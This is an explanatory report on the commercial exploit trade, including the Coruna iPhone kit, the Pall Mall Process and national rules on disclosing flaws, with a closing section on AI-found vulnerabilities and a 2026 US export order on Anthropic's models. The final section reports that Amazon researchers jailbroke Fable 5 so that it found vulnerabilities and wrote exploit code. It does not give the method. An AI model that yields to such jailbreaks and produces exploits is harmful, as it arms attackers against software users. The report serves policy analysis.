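Coruna contained 23 exploits, which formed five complete chains. Between them, the chains covered iPhones running software from iOS 13, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) identifies three users in 2025:

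| When Google saw it | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | A small number of chosen people |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | A criminal group operating from China | Anyone who opened its fake finance and cryptocurrency sites on a vulnerable iPhone |

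The code was the same each time, so the later groups cannot have found the flaws themselves. Somebody had given, sold or lost a copy to them. The criminals changed the kit to install software that looked for bank details, emptied cryptocurrency wallets and wrote its log messages in Chinese.

Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw Coruna exploit them, as Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) points out. When Google recovered the browser exploit in February 2025, Apple's fix for that flaw was 13 months old. The kit therefore worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them, and it stopped if a phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting.

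The exploits were old but still worked well enough for a large campaign. *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*, published by SecurityWeek, reports that the mobile security firm iVerify, which analysed the kit separately, called the campaign the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones. The number of people at risk apparently grew as the exploits aged, because each new user of the kit was less selective than the last. In March 2026 the American cyber defence agency ordered federal agencies to patch three of the flaws.

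Google says it is "unclear" how the kit spread, but thinks its spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits. The criminals once deployed a debug version by mistake, with the developers' internal code names still readable, which supports that view. A group that had pieced Coruna together from other people's attacks would probably not have had that version. The criminals more likely got it, perhaps through several intermediaries, from someone with access to the original files.

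### Was Coruna Trenchant's work?

Google did not say who built Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes iVerify's Cole, who judged from the code that these were "very likely US government tools". It also cites TechCrunch, which spoke to two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools. Both said, on condition of anonymity, that Trenchant had at least partly developed Coruna.

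The blog treats TechCrunch's report as proof of the American origin, but the report relies on two anonymous sources, which is not enough to settle the question. The technical evidence is suggestive at best. Google found comments in fluent English throughout the code, but people write fluent English in many countries. Two of the exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed in 2023, but anyone could have studied those flaws once they were public.

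Even if Trenchant did build part of Coruna, Williams may not have leaked it. The dates fit, since he was selling to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, from 2022, and a suspected Russian group was using the kit by 2025. But the first user Google saw was a surveillance vendor's customer, and no public record connects that vendor with Operation Zero. Williams sold only eight items and Coruna has 23 exploits, but that doesn't rule him out, because Trenchant sold some of its tools as bundles of several components, so one item could contain many exploits. Prosecutors could settle much of this by naming the items, but they have kept the details under seal.

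### The Shadow Brokers precedent

An earlier, larger leak began in August 2016, when an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools that researchers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June NotPetya, an even more costly attack, used the same exploit. The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

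How the Shadow Brokers got the tools remains unknown, and they may not have been the first outsiders to have them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec suggested the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an American attack.

### Three routes and their safeguards

These cases show three ways an exploit can leave a trusted holder: insider theft, resale, and recovery by others when it is used. A safeguard against one may offer no protection against the others.

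Insider theft calls for limits on what any one employee can copy, and for logs that someone else reviews. Trenchant's isolated network was meant to keep out hackers on the internet, and nothing in the case suggests that it failed to do so. But Williams was already inside and could read the logs that might have exposed him. The company then had him oversee the inquiry, so both the logs and the inquiry depended on him. The FBI was the first to notice the missing code, and it later identified the thief.

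Trenchant was not the first exploit supplier to face this problem. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a 2018 case in which a former NSO employee allegedly stole the company's source code and tried to sell it. Companies that guard powerful AI models must also trust their administrators.

Resale is harder to police because it happens between parties who both want secrecy. A ban on resale binds only the customer who accepted it. Trenchant's rule that only allied governments could buy its tools did not bind Operation Zero, which had never agreed to it. The Treasury says Operation Zero sold some of the stolen tools to at least one other unauthorised user. Williams recognised code he had written in use by a South Korean broker but, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), still sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. Sanctions are the main safeguard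 left at the resale stage, and in this case they came almost four years after Williams's first sale.

An exploit can leak through use even when employees are loyal and customers are careful, because every attack puts at least part of it within reach of a skilled defender or a rival spy agency. The owner can lower this risk by attacking fewer people, but can remove it only by not using the exploit. Recovering exploits from attacks also helps defenders. Google recovered all five of Coruna's chains from the criminals' own websites, then added the sites it had identified to the list of dangerous pages that browsers block.

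Patching is the only safeguard that works against all three routes, although EternalBlue and Coruna both did great damage after patches existed. When Trenchant discovered in October 2024 that a broker had its code, somebody could have warned the companies whose products the code attacked. A warning would have protected those companies' users, but Trenchant would have lost a product and its government customers a source of intelligence. Because prosecutors have never named the products, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone warned the companies.

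## The Pall Mall Process and its voluntary rules

Licences, blacklists and prosecutions deal with one sale, one company or one theft at a time. In February 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a broader effort to agree on standards for the whole trade. It has produced a declaration, a code of practice for governments (April 2025) and guidelines for companies (November 2026). All three are voluntary and put little burden on defenders, but there is not much evidence that they have changed what governments buy or what companies sell.

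The process covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning exploits, spyware and hacking services sold on a market. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the United States used sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions, mostly against commercial spyware, while Britain and France used the process to set out principles for a wider range of hacking tools. The organisers do not want to abolish the trade. Britain's NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*, calls these tools "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" for dealing with serious crime and security threats.

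### Who backed each text

Published counts of the supporters differ, mainly because they refer to different texts and dates.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Governments and organisations at the London conference | 27 (25 states and 2 organisations) |
| April 2025 | States and organisations at the Paris conference | 45 |
| April 2025 | Supporters of the Code in its first week | 21 |
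| 25 April 2025 | Supporters of the Code | 25 |
| By November 2026 | Supporters of the Code | 27 |
| November 2026 | Countries at the third conference | 43 |
| November 2026 | Governments endorsing the industry guidelines | 14 |

The London figure comes from the declaration in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) and leaves out Slovenia, which joined the list a year late. The Paris attendance comes from the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The Code's first-week count is from CyberScoop's *Cyber experts offer lukewarm praise for voluntary code*, and the list of 25 is from the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). The last three figures are from Martin (2026), *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*.

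The 27 participants on the London list and the 27 supporters of the Code are different groups, although Infosecurity Magazine treats them as the same nations. Eight of the Code's first 25 supporters, including Austria, Ghana and the Netherlands, were not on the London list. Nine states that were on it, including Australia, Canada and Singapore, had not joined the Code by 25 April 2025. Being on the London list also meant less than supporting the Code, because the declaration lists participants only as "represented", although a UK government web page describes them as having signed it.

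About half of the Code's supporters did not endorse the guidelines, and nobody has explained why. Martin also calls the reason unclear, but refers to "the remaining 15" supporters, whereas subtracting the 14 endorsers from the Code's 27 supporters leaves 13. Fifteen would be right if two of the 14 had never signed the Code, but it may be a mistake.

The United States did not sign the Code at its launch, but it joined within three weeks and later endorsed the guidelines too. An observer quoted by SecurityBrief Asia took its initial absence as a possible sign that it was withdrawing from multilateral efforts.

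The absence of Israel, India and Russia matters more. Israel, India and Italy are home to 25 of the 43 spyware makers that SIPRI located, but only Italy was on the London list or among the Code's first 25 supporters. Russia, where Operation Zero is based, was on neither list. The Code's first 25 supporters do include Greece, Ireland and Hungary, which all hosted companies in the Intellexa group.

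### The declaration of February 2024

The declaration commits its participants to little beyond further talks. They agreed to meet again in France and to organise their work around the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Under these principles, people in the trade should obey the law, avoid unintended harm, check on buyers and sellers, and know where their products come from.

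Fourteen companies and industry bodies attended, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the bounty firm HackerOne. Martin notes that the businesses whose products had been linked to abuses did not attend. The first discussion of how spyware vendors should behave was therefore largely among their critics, targets and customers.

The annex of working definitions is probably the most useful part of the London text. It defines the exploit market as the commercial trade in zero-day vulnerabilities and exploits that enable intrusion, and it excludes bug bounties and other payments for defensive research. The governments that wrote the 2013 Wassenaar entry took four years to make a similar exception. The London drafters had an easier job because their text is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement.

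### What governments promised in the Code

Britain and France consulted outside groups before drafting the Code. According to the UK government's *Pall Mall Process Consultation Summary Report*, respondents thought the market's incentives were unbalanced. The Code tries to correct this through the two kinds of power governments have over the trade.

As regulators, supporters undertake to:

- consider the risk of repression and serious human rights abuses when they decide on export licences
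- license exports only to a specific end user and for a defined, lawful purpose
- identify ways to punish people and companies behind irresponsible use, such as prosecution or financial and travel restrictions
- provide procedures, "where necessary", for victims who seek redress.

The second item is stricter than some past practice. Italy's 2015 licence for Hacking Team covered sales to many countries at once, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule about specific end users. The rule could also make it harder to hide a customer behind a reseller.

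As customers, supporters undertake to:

- use these tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security or investigating serious crime
- record who authorises their use, and let a court or another independent body review it
- assess vendors' security standards and respect for human rights
- define a process for deciding what to do about vulnerabilities that come to light.

Supporters also commit to try to reduce the risk that government hackers will use their skills irresponsibly after leaving for private work. This is relevant to cases like that of Peter Williams, who worked for Australian signals intelligence before he stole exploits from Trenchant, although Australia was not among the first 25 supporters.

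Much of the Code is weakly worded. Of its 47 listed practices, 17 begin with an undertaking to explore opportunities. These include excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, requiring vendors to know their customers, and updating export control regimes. A government could comply with all three without adopting any of the measures.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American group that speaks for security researchers and companies, points out two larger omissions. Supporters do not have to stop buying high-risk spyware or tell a software maker when they buy or use a zero-day in its product. The commitment on vulnerabilities requires only a decision-making process, so a government could meet it with a process that kept every flaw secret. The Code would not have required any government to warn the makers of the affected products when Trenchant learned that a foreign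 broker had its code.

The Center was happier with the treatment of defenders. The text recognises penetration testing, bug bounties and coordinated disclosure as legitimate, which the Center credits to its own lobbying. The Center still worries that references to controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing. That risk looks modest, because the relevant passage concerns researchers under government contract and is only a request that states explore the idea.

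### What the guidelines ask of companies

The guidelines of 11 November 2026 apply to businesses that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools. Governments, but not companies, endorsed them. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) describes four main parts: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance.

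Companies should first vet their customers. A vendor that sells directly to a police force can check that force's record. A company learns much less from vetting a reseller, whose business may consist of hiding the real customer.

After selling a product, a company should have technical safeguards against misuse. These include access controls, such as encryption, and continuous checks on who can use the product. The company should also have systems for monitoring and reporting abuse. Intelligence agencies that hide their targets even from their suppliers may be reluctant to accept this.

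If there is a credible risk of serious misuse, the company should stop both sales and support. Stopping support could seriously disrupt a spyware customer, who needs a steady supply of new exploits, but it has much less effect on the buyer of a single exploit, who already has the code and may be able to use it for years.

The provision on remedies is the weakest. Companies need only "consider" them for victims of human rights abuses, according to Martin.

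The guidelines left out some stronger ideas, including Access Now's call for a mandatory kill switch, which would let a company disable its product remotely. CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* reports that officials, companies and campaigners discussed whether vendors should be responsible for a kill switch when they met to consider the planned guidelines at a security conference in Washington in January 2026. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous.

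Neither Martin nor Starks mentions a duty for companies that buy zero-days to report them to the software's makers. Brokers would be unlikely to accept such a duty voluntarily, because the value of their stock depends on secrecy.

### Pressure without penalties

The guidelines set no penalty for companies that ignore them, so any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. According to Lawfare, the organisers hope to change suppliers' behaviour and began with a code for states because states shape the market as buyers and users.

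In principle, this could work without a treaty. A government could write the guidelines into its contracts, or its licensing office could treat a company's refusal to follow them as a reason to deny a licence. A foreign official at the Washington discussion said governments could also shun companies that did not sign up and discourage others from buying from them. A company would then comply if the business it kept by doing so was worth more than the business it had to give up plus the cost of the checks.

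The companies may not yet see a reason to follow the rules. "I haven't heard anything that makes me want to do any of this," one participant said. Another conceded that vendors might make more money in countries that ignore the rules, but argued that complying would let a company stay in the trade without contributing to the persecution of people targeted with its technology. The most practical suggestion was to streamline procurement across governments, which would reward compliance by letting a vendor do business with several governments at once, something small companies want.

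The threat of lost contracts also depends on which governments make it. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* finds that signatories are more likely than other countries to already have strong oversight of government surveillance. It predicts that the industry will split, with some companies serving the signatories and others serving markets where abuse is likely. If that happens, the guidelines will change who sells to whom, but the governments most likely to misuse spyware will still have suppliers.

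Even signatories might not use their buying power. ICE resumed its contract with the spyware vendor Paragon a few months after the United States joined the Code. This may not have broken the Code, which calls for governments to assess their vendors but doesn't specify which ones to reject.

Companies with bad records that promise to reform pose a more awkward problem. The foreign official at the Washington discussion worried that vendors would use the rules to "launder irresponsible behavior". One participant wanted clear punishment for companies that sign up and then misbehave, while another thought punitive rules would keep out the firms most in need of reform. Both concerns are reasonable, but buyers have little reason to trust a promise to reform that they cannot check.

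### Evidence from the first year

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that had signed the Code. It adds that spyware companies were still present, or had technical infrastructure, in seven signatory countries: the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland.

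Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia* describes what appears to be the same study, by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine. The researchers examined companies that develop, license or support tools for remote access, data extraction and covert surveillance. They concluded that 21 of the 31 largest makers operate outside international regulatory frameworks, particularly in Israel, India and Russia. Since India and Russia belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and Israel applies its control list, the researchers presumably meant the Pall Mall Process or something similar.

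This method suits a survey of companies better than a judgement about governments. Neither account explains how the researchers decided whether a state had changed its behaviour. They might have compared licence refusals before and after the Code, read procurement rules or interviewed officials. It is therefore unclear whether they looked closely and found no change or had too little public information to find any. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but that there is no clear way to track them.

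The list of seven countries is also a poor test, because supporters of the Code never promised to expel spyware companies and recognise that the tools have legitimate uses. The number of refused licences or excluded vendors would be a much better measure of whether they had kept their promises.

The study's market figures are also questionable. It puts the commercial spyware market at over $55 billion in 2025 and $168.7 billion in 2033. Divided among the 43 makers that SIPRI located, the 2025 figure would mean average sales of more than $1 billion, in an industry where NSO struggled with about $500 million of debt. Either the estimate is far too high or it includes much besides spyware.

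The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, whose members are technology companies, has its own reasons to accept a pessimistic finding. In *Tech Accord response Code of Practice consultation March 2025* (2025), it argued that the trade rewards people for exploiting flaws instead of reporting them. The Ukrainian side had less reason to belittle the process, since a member of parliament quoted alongside the study wanted Ukraine to join.

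The number of EU states that require authorisation to export unlisted surveillance products has doubled from five to ten since October 2024, which is some evidence that the Code has had an effect. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members had signed the Code by late April 2025, so some of the ten may well be among them. But governments could have adopted those rules for other reasons, and a year is a short time to change export law or procurement. The study gives fair reason to doubt that the Code has had much effect, but does not establish that it has had none.

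### The argument over voluntary rules

Human rights groups wanted more from the guidelines. Besides kill switches, campaigners had asked for more transparency and stronger due diligence. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks that the guidelines reflected a compromise between groups with often contradictory views. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre said there was little evidence that spyware companies met even their minimum responsibilities under international standards. She called for binding conditions on government purchases, notification of victims, and enforceable law. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026), published before the guidelines, had also urged states to work towards a binding framework.

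Martin reports a different complaint from some participants, who thought Britain and France were trying to restrict other states' access to hacking tools while promoting their own spyware industries. A country that suspects this has little reason to accept the organisers' idea of responsible use.

The French Foreign Ministry defended the approach when it announced the guidelines, saying that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code" because a promise made before other governments, industry and citizens is a commitment. It added that the guidelines do not call into question uses that states themselves consider legitimate for national security, defence or fighting organised crime.

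The second statement weakens the first. Governments accused of spying on journalists or opponents often invoke national security, and under the ministry's reading they still judge their own conduct. Public promises can still pressure a government that cares about its reputation, but that pressure is weaker when only about half of the Code's supporters endorse the next text.

There are good practical reasons not to wait for a treaty, because negotiations could take years and the states most likely to refuse would include some that host large vendors. But governments don't need a treaty to adopt the binding conditions on purchases that Khandhadai demands. Any government could put them in its own contracts now, and the United States restricted federal purchases of spyware on its own in 2023. The harder problem may be that governments are unwilling to give up tools that their own police and intelligence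 agencies want.

Pytlak was more positive about the outcome than the campaigners. She said the final guidelines balanced national security and human rights better than earlier drafts, but that the process would need to show results soon to keep its support.

### AI models and flaws found by AI

The 2024 declaration does not mention AI. The Code mentions it once, in its preface, where supporters predict that AI will help defenders but will also make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor and regulate. None of the Code's 47 practices deals with AI models specifically.

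Neither Martin nor Starks reports any provision in the industry guidelines on AI models or on flaws that AI finds, though the guidelines may still contain one. Starks reports that AI's effect on the process was a key topic at the November meeting, and the French ministry said work would continue because AI and automation raise new questions.

The Pall Mall declaration's definitions could cover some AI models. They include tools from companies that sell ready-made means of breaking into computers, and "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies". A general-purpose model that writes working exploits might fall into the second category, which, unlike the Wassenaar entry, is not limited to products specially designed for intrusion. But the definitions are only illustrative and place no obligations on AI developers.

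Flaws found by AI are easier to classify. The declaration defines the exploit market by what people sell, however they found it, so the market includes a broker who sells a zero-day discovered by a model but not a company that pays for the same discovery to fix its software. The Code's commitment on vulnerabilities doesn't depend on the method of discovery either, so a government that defines a process for flaws found by its own staff would have little reason to exclude those found by a model.

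## Governments' claims on newly found flaws

The Pall Mall Code leaves each government to decide how it handles newly found flaws. China, the United States and the European Union had already made different choices. China requires companies to report new flaws to the state within two days. US agencies decide which of the flaws they hold to reveal to vendors. The EU requires reports only on flaws that attackers are already using. None of these systems directly addresses an AI developer that holds thousands of unpatched flaws in other people's software.

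### What each rule requires

The Chinese regulation took effect on 1 September 2021. The industry ministry (MIIT), the internet regulator and the police ministry issued it jointly (Mok, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, 2021). Companies must report a flaw to MIIT within 48 hours of discovering it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study of the system, that this duty extends to flaws in products a company merely uses. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not reported a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool that it doesn't own. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the 48-hour deadline.

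Independent researchers have no express duty to report flaws to MIIT. They may tell the manufacturer, which must then tell MIIT. But they may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT, and they may not release code that demonstrates the attack. In 2017, the police ministry had already stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, where they used to reveal flaws for prize money. The law firm Garrigues puts the maximum fine for a supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw at 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), far less than brokers pay for a good phone exploit.

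In the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies weigh what they could gain by using a flaw against the harm of leaving it unfixed. The process places no duty on companies or researchers. It was secret until 2017, when the White House released a charter that put the National Security Council in charge, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

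The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report "actively exploited" flaws since 11 September 2026. A flaw meets this definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The article of the Act that Brombach quotes requires manufacturers to notify only the authorities, although he describes the reports as public.

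### One flaw under all three

Suppose a researcher tells the maker of a corporate VPN device that anyone can log in to it without a password. Nobody has exploited the flaw yet. The company needs nine days to produce a patch, the time from report to patch that Cary and Del Rosso cite for 2018–2019.

| System | Who in government learns of it | When | Who could use it before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
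| China | MIIT, then the police ministry and the national response centre | MIIT by Wednesday, the others at an unspecified later point | Security services that receive the shared report |
| United States | Nobody, unless an agency already has the flaw | No report is due | An agency that found or bought the flaw and decided to keep it |
| EU, no attacks | Nobody | No report is due | Nobody new |
| EU, attack discovered on Friday | A national response team and ENISA | Early warning by Saturday, full notification by Monday | The attackers, and potentially anyone who obtains the report |

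The Chinese state would know about the flaw for at least seven days before customers could install a patch. The European authorities would have the full notification for about two days, and they would receive it only because an attack had already happened.

A company that sells a device worldwide must follow the Chinese rule along with the others. An American manufacturer could therefore have to report a flaw to a Chinese ministry but not to its own government. Cary and Del Rosso found that at least some foreign companies comply.

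A European report is less useful to a spy because someone else is already using the flaw and a patch is probably on the way, but it is still worth stealing while devices remain unpatched. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention a December 2025 regulation that lets authorities delay passing on a report in some cases, which could limit how many people see the most dangerous reports.

If a manufacturer discovers that someone is using a flaw in its product to infect phones with spyware, its report under the European rule may reach a government that has bought the same exploit. That government would then learn that its tool had been found. It is also unclear whether a police force with a warrant counts as a "malicious actor" under the rule, and the manufacturer usually can't tell who the attacker is.

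### How far Chinese reports travel

Fairly strong evidence indicates that Chinese intelligence can see some of the reports. The regulation requires MIIT to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national response centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database, whose partners receive reports. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Another partner is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

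Companies also supply flaws directly to the MSS. It runs a separate database with 151 private partners, which must submit a set number of flaws each year to keep their status. From those requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the partners must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Actual submissions may differ from these required minimums, and the database's public entries don't show which company supplied each flaw.

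It is harder to show that the MSS uses what it receives from the 2021 system. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso are more careful, and the evidence they present is mostly indirect:

- Recorded Future's analysis from 2017 indicated that the MSS database published some serious flaws late, probably so that its hackers could use them first. That supports the suspicion, but it concerns a different database and predates the regulation.
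- Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the regulation. Cary and Del Rosso point out that the data covered less than a year.
- CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company also said that it was receiving far fewer reports from China. This suggests that MIIT isn't passing reports on to manufacturers, though researchers may also have reported less.

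Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* complicates the Microsoft finding. It reports that China's observed use of zero-days has fallen since 2023, and interprets this as a sign of stockpiling. That may be right, but neither trend tests the theory if a rise is taken to show that the regulation is feeding attacks and a fall to show that it is feeding a stockpile. Observed use also depends on how often investigators catch the attackers.

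The system may also help Chinese defenders. Security companies with access to the reports could write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that companies have that access.

American policy may also have reduced reports of flaws from China. An earlier Atlantic Council study, which Cary and Del Rosso summarise, found that certain Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List. The blacklisting may therefore have harmed anyone who used the affected software.

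### What the American count leaves out

The US government discloses some of the flaws it knows about, but nobody outside it can calculate what share. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives only the number disclosed, which was 39 in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 came from new submissions. The other ten came from earlier years' cases that were reconsidered, so agencies had presumably withheld those flaws for a time.

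Calculating the disclosure rate also requires the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, which is classified. The published figure of 29 disclosures would be a rate of 64% if agencies had submitted 45 new flaws that year, but under 10% if they had submitted 300.

Even the classified rate would miss some flaws. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that agencies can withhold certain flaws from review, and that only Congress's intelligence committees are told how many. If agencies used these exemptions often, the government could disclose nearly everything it reviewed and still keep a large stock of undisclosed flaws.

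The appendix should also state how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, but it lists the number as "unknown". Similar appendices should exist for every year since 2018, though the office had released only this one when Zero Day reported on the matter. The public can't check whether disclosure led to repairs, which are the main reason for having a disclosure process.

### Thousands of flaws at one company

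By early September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws to 392 open-source projects through Project Glasswing, according to *Policy Pulse*. That is about 59 times as many as the US government's process disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Only 421 of the flaws were known to have patches, so Anthropic and the maintainers knew of as many as 1,879 flaws for which users had no fix.

Under the Chinese rule, the government could learn of some AI-found flaws without demanding anything from the developer. If an American developer reports a flaw to a company that does business in China, that company must tell MIIT within 48 hours. Volunteer maintainers may have no such duty, but a Chinese company that uses their software and learns of the flaw probably does, as the Alibaba Cloud case suggests. Many of these flaws take far more than nine days to patch, so an AI developer that reports them privately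 could still give the Chinese state a long head start.

The EU rule requires manufacturers, not finders, to report a flaw, and only once attackers exploit it. It therefore doesn't give governments early access to a private company's list of newly found flaws. The American equities process applies to such a list only if an agency obtains some of the flaws.

### An American request for early sight

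The United States asked for access in 2026, but only on a voluntary basis. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is separate from that month's export order. It directed the Treasury to work with other agencies and the AI industry on a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports.

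Gold Eagle checks flaws found with AI, removes duplicates, and passes the results to vendors through a platform that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, already used. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, stresses that the scheme does not replace existing disclosure programmes. Nothing suggests that it can force a company to fix a flaw (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

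That help would be valuable when AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Cary and Del Rosso argued in 2023 that the United States would gain little from a mandatory database like China's, partly because vendors patched so quickly that defenders had no time to use early reports. The slow patching of the flaws Glasswing found weakens that argument. But they also warned that foreign spies would target such a database, and slow patching would keep a stolen list useful for longer.

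Gold Eagle also raises the question of whether American spy agencies may use a submitted flaw before the vendor fixes it. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the order, which gives the director of the NSA, an agency that also looks for flaws to exploit, a part in forming the clearinghouse. The White House's announcement describes only defensive work and does not address the question. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). There is no public evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle's reports for spying. Unlike the Chinese system, Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a developer that distrusts it can report to maintainers directly.

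The same order calls for a voluntary framework that may be more useful to the government than a list of flaws. Under it, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This access comes with protections covering confidentiality and use, among other things, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Unless those protections forbid it, an agency could spend that time using the models to search widely used software for flaws. By June, testing of Claude Mythos Preview had already uncovered flaws in secret American government systems and software, according to Fadilpašić's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (2026).

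The equities process was set up to handle the kind of flaw that an agency finds this way. In September, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to that process, which suggests that the government had not made adequate changes by then.

A government can more easily justify keeping a flaw secret if nobody else is likely to find it. At RAND's median rate of 5.76% a year, the chance that someone else would find and disclose the flaw within five years is about 26%. If we assume AI tripled the yearly rate, the chance would be about 61%. Neither figure counts cases where rival spies find the flaw and keep it secret.

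## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited AI developers to let the government examine new models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to two of its models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The licence requirement lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

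### Release, shutdown and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards meant to block its strongest hacking abilities. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company immediately and without public comment. The department has often used such letters to stop American firms from supplying chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.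 Apart from US permanent residents, it covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A Bloomberg report, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic disabled both models within hours and kept its other models running. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

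The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other partners, American and foreign, could regain access to the model.

### What Amazon found

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known but had not mentioned the exploit code.

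Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

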